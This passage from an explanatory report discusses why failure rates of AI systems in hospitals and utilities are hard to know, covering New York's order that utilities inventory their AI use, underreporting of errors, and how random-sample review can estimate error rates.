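The most informative figure may be the 35% who couldn't say whether any such errors had occurred, even though their job is to know about them. A reporting network can't make up for this, because nobody reports an error they haven't recognised. ECRI itself ranks the failure to recognise and report harm fifth among its ten main patient safety concerns for 2026, and the problem is much older than AI.

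### New York's inquiry into utilities

Regulators are only beginning to ask utilities where they use AI. On September 17, 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list all their uses of AI within 60 days and to disclose their AI policies, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The commission plans to compare those policies with accepted AI governance frameworks. Its concerns include configuration errors, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) says utilities will have to report twice a year.

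This inventory is more modest than an audit, which is what the trade press called it. The commission will learn which utilities use AI to predict outages or to find trees near power lines, but it won't learn how often the predictions are wrong unless it also asks for results. The inventory is still a sensible first step, because regulators can't check systems they don't know about.

Even the utility may find it difficult to check a past decision. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who believes that most utilities could not work out afterwards what information an AI system had used, what it had done and why. This is one person's judgement, but if it is right, an investigator asking why software had ranked a failed transformer as low-risk might have nothing to examine. At a minimum, the utility would need to store the inputs, the software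 version, the output and any changes staff made.

An opinion piece in Utility Dive makes a similar claim about software that screens security warnings. In its example, a system flags 10,000 events a day and an AI tool reduces them to 500 for staff to investigate, leaving 9,500 that nobody looks at. If the utility checked a random sample of 300 of those and found no real attacks, it could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% were real, but 1% of 9,500 is still 95 a day. A low error rate can therefore be hard to confirm even with good records.

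### Why nobody can give a failure rate

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of uses, and for most AI systems both numbers are missing. Suppose clinicians file 50 error reports about one AI scribe and 10 about another. If the first scribe wrote a million notes and the second wrote 20,000, the rates are 5 and 50 reports per 100,000 notes. A buyer who knew only the number of reports would probably choose the second scribe, even though its rate is ten times higher.

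The count of failures is also incomplete. If staff at one hospital report half of the errors and staff at another report one in 50, the first hospital will appear to have 25 times as many errors even if both have the same number. Similarly, a hospital that starts monitoring its models properly may seem to get worse because it finds more of its errors.

The choice of unit also matters. Lee and colleagues found that makers had recalled 6.3% of the 950 FDA-cleared devices they studied. This rate per product does not give the risk to a patient, because one recalled device may have read ten scans and another ten million. ECRI's 9% is a share of survey respondents, some of whom may have been describing the same event. The number of operations using the TruDi surgical system isn't public, so the public count of injury reports can't be converted to a rate per operation.

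Organisations have plenty of operating data, such as logs of each prediction and each alert that staff dismissed. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) examines when such records can support a claim about how well a system works. Logs can show how often a system was used, but a log of alerts doesn't record which patients were ill. To estimate a failure rate, somebody has to check a random sample.

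A hospital could estimate an AI scribe's error rate without much difficulty. If the scribe writes 10,000 notes a month, and reviewers compare 200 of them with the recordings and find errors in 30, the estimated error rate is 15% of notes, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 20%. At ten minutes a note, the review takes about 33 hours.
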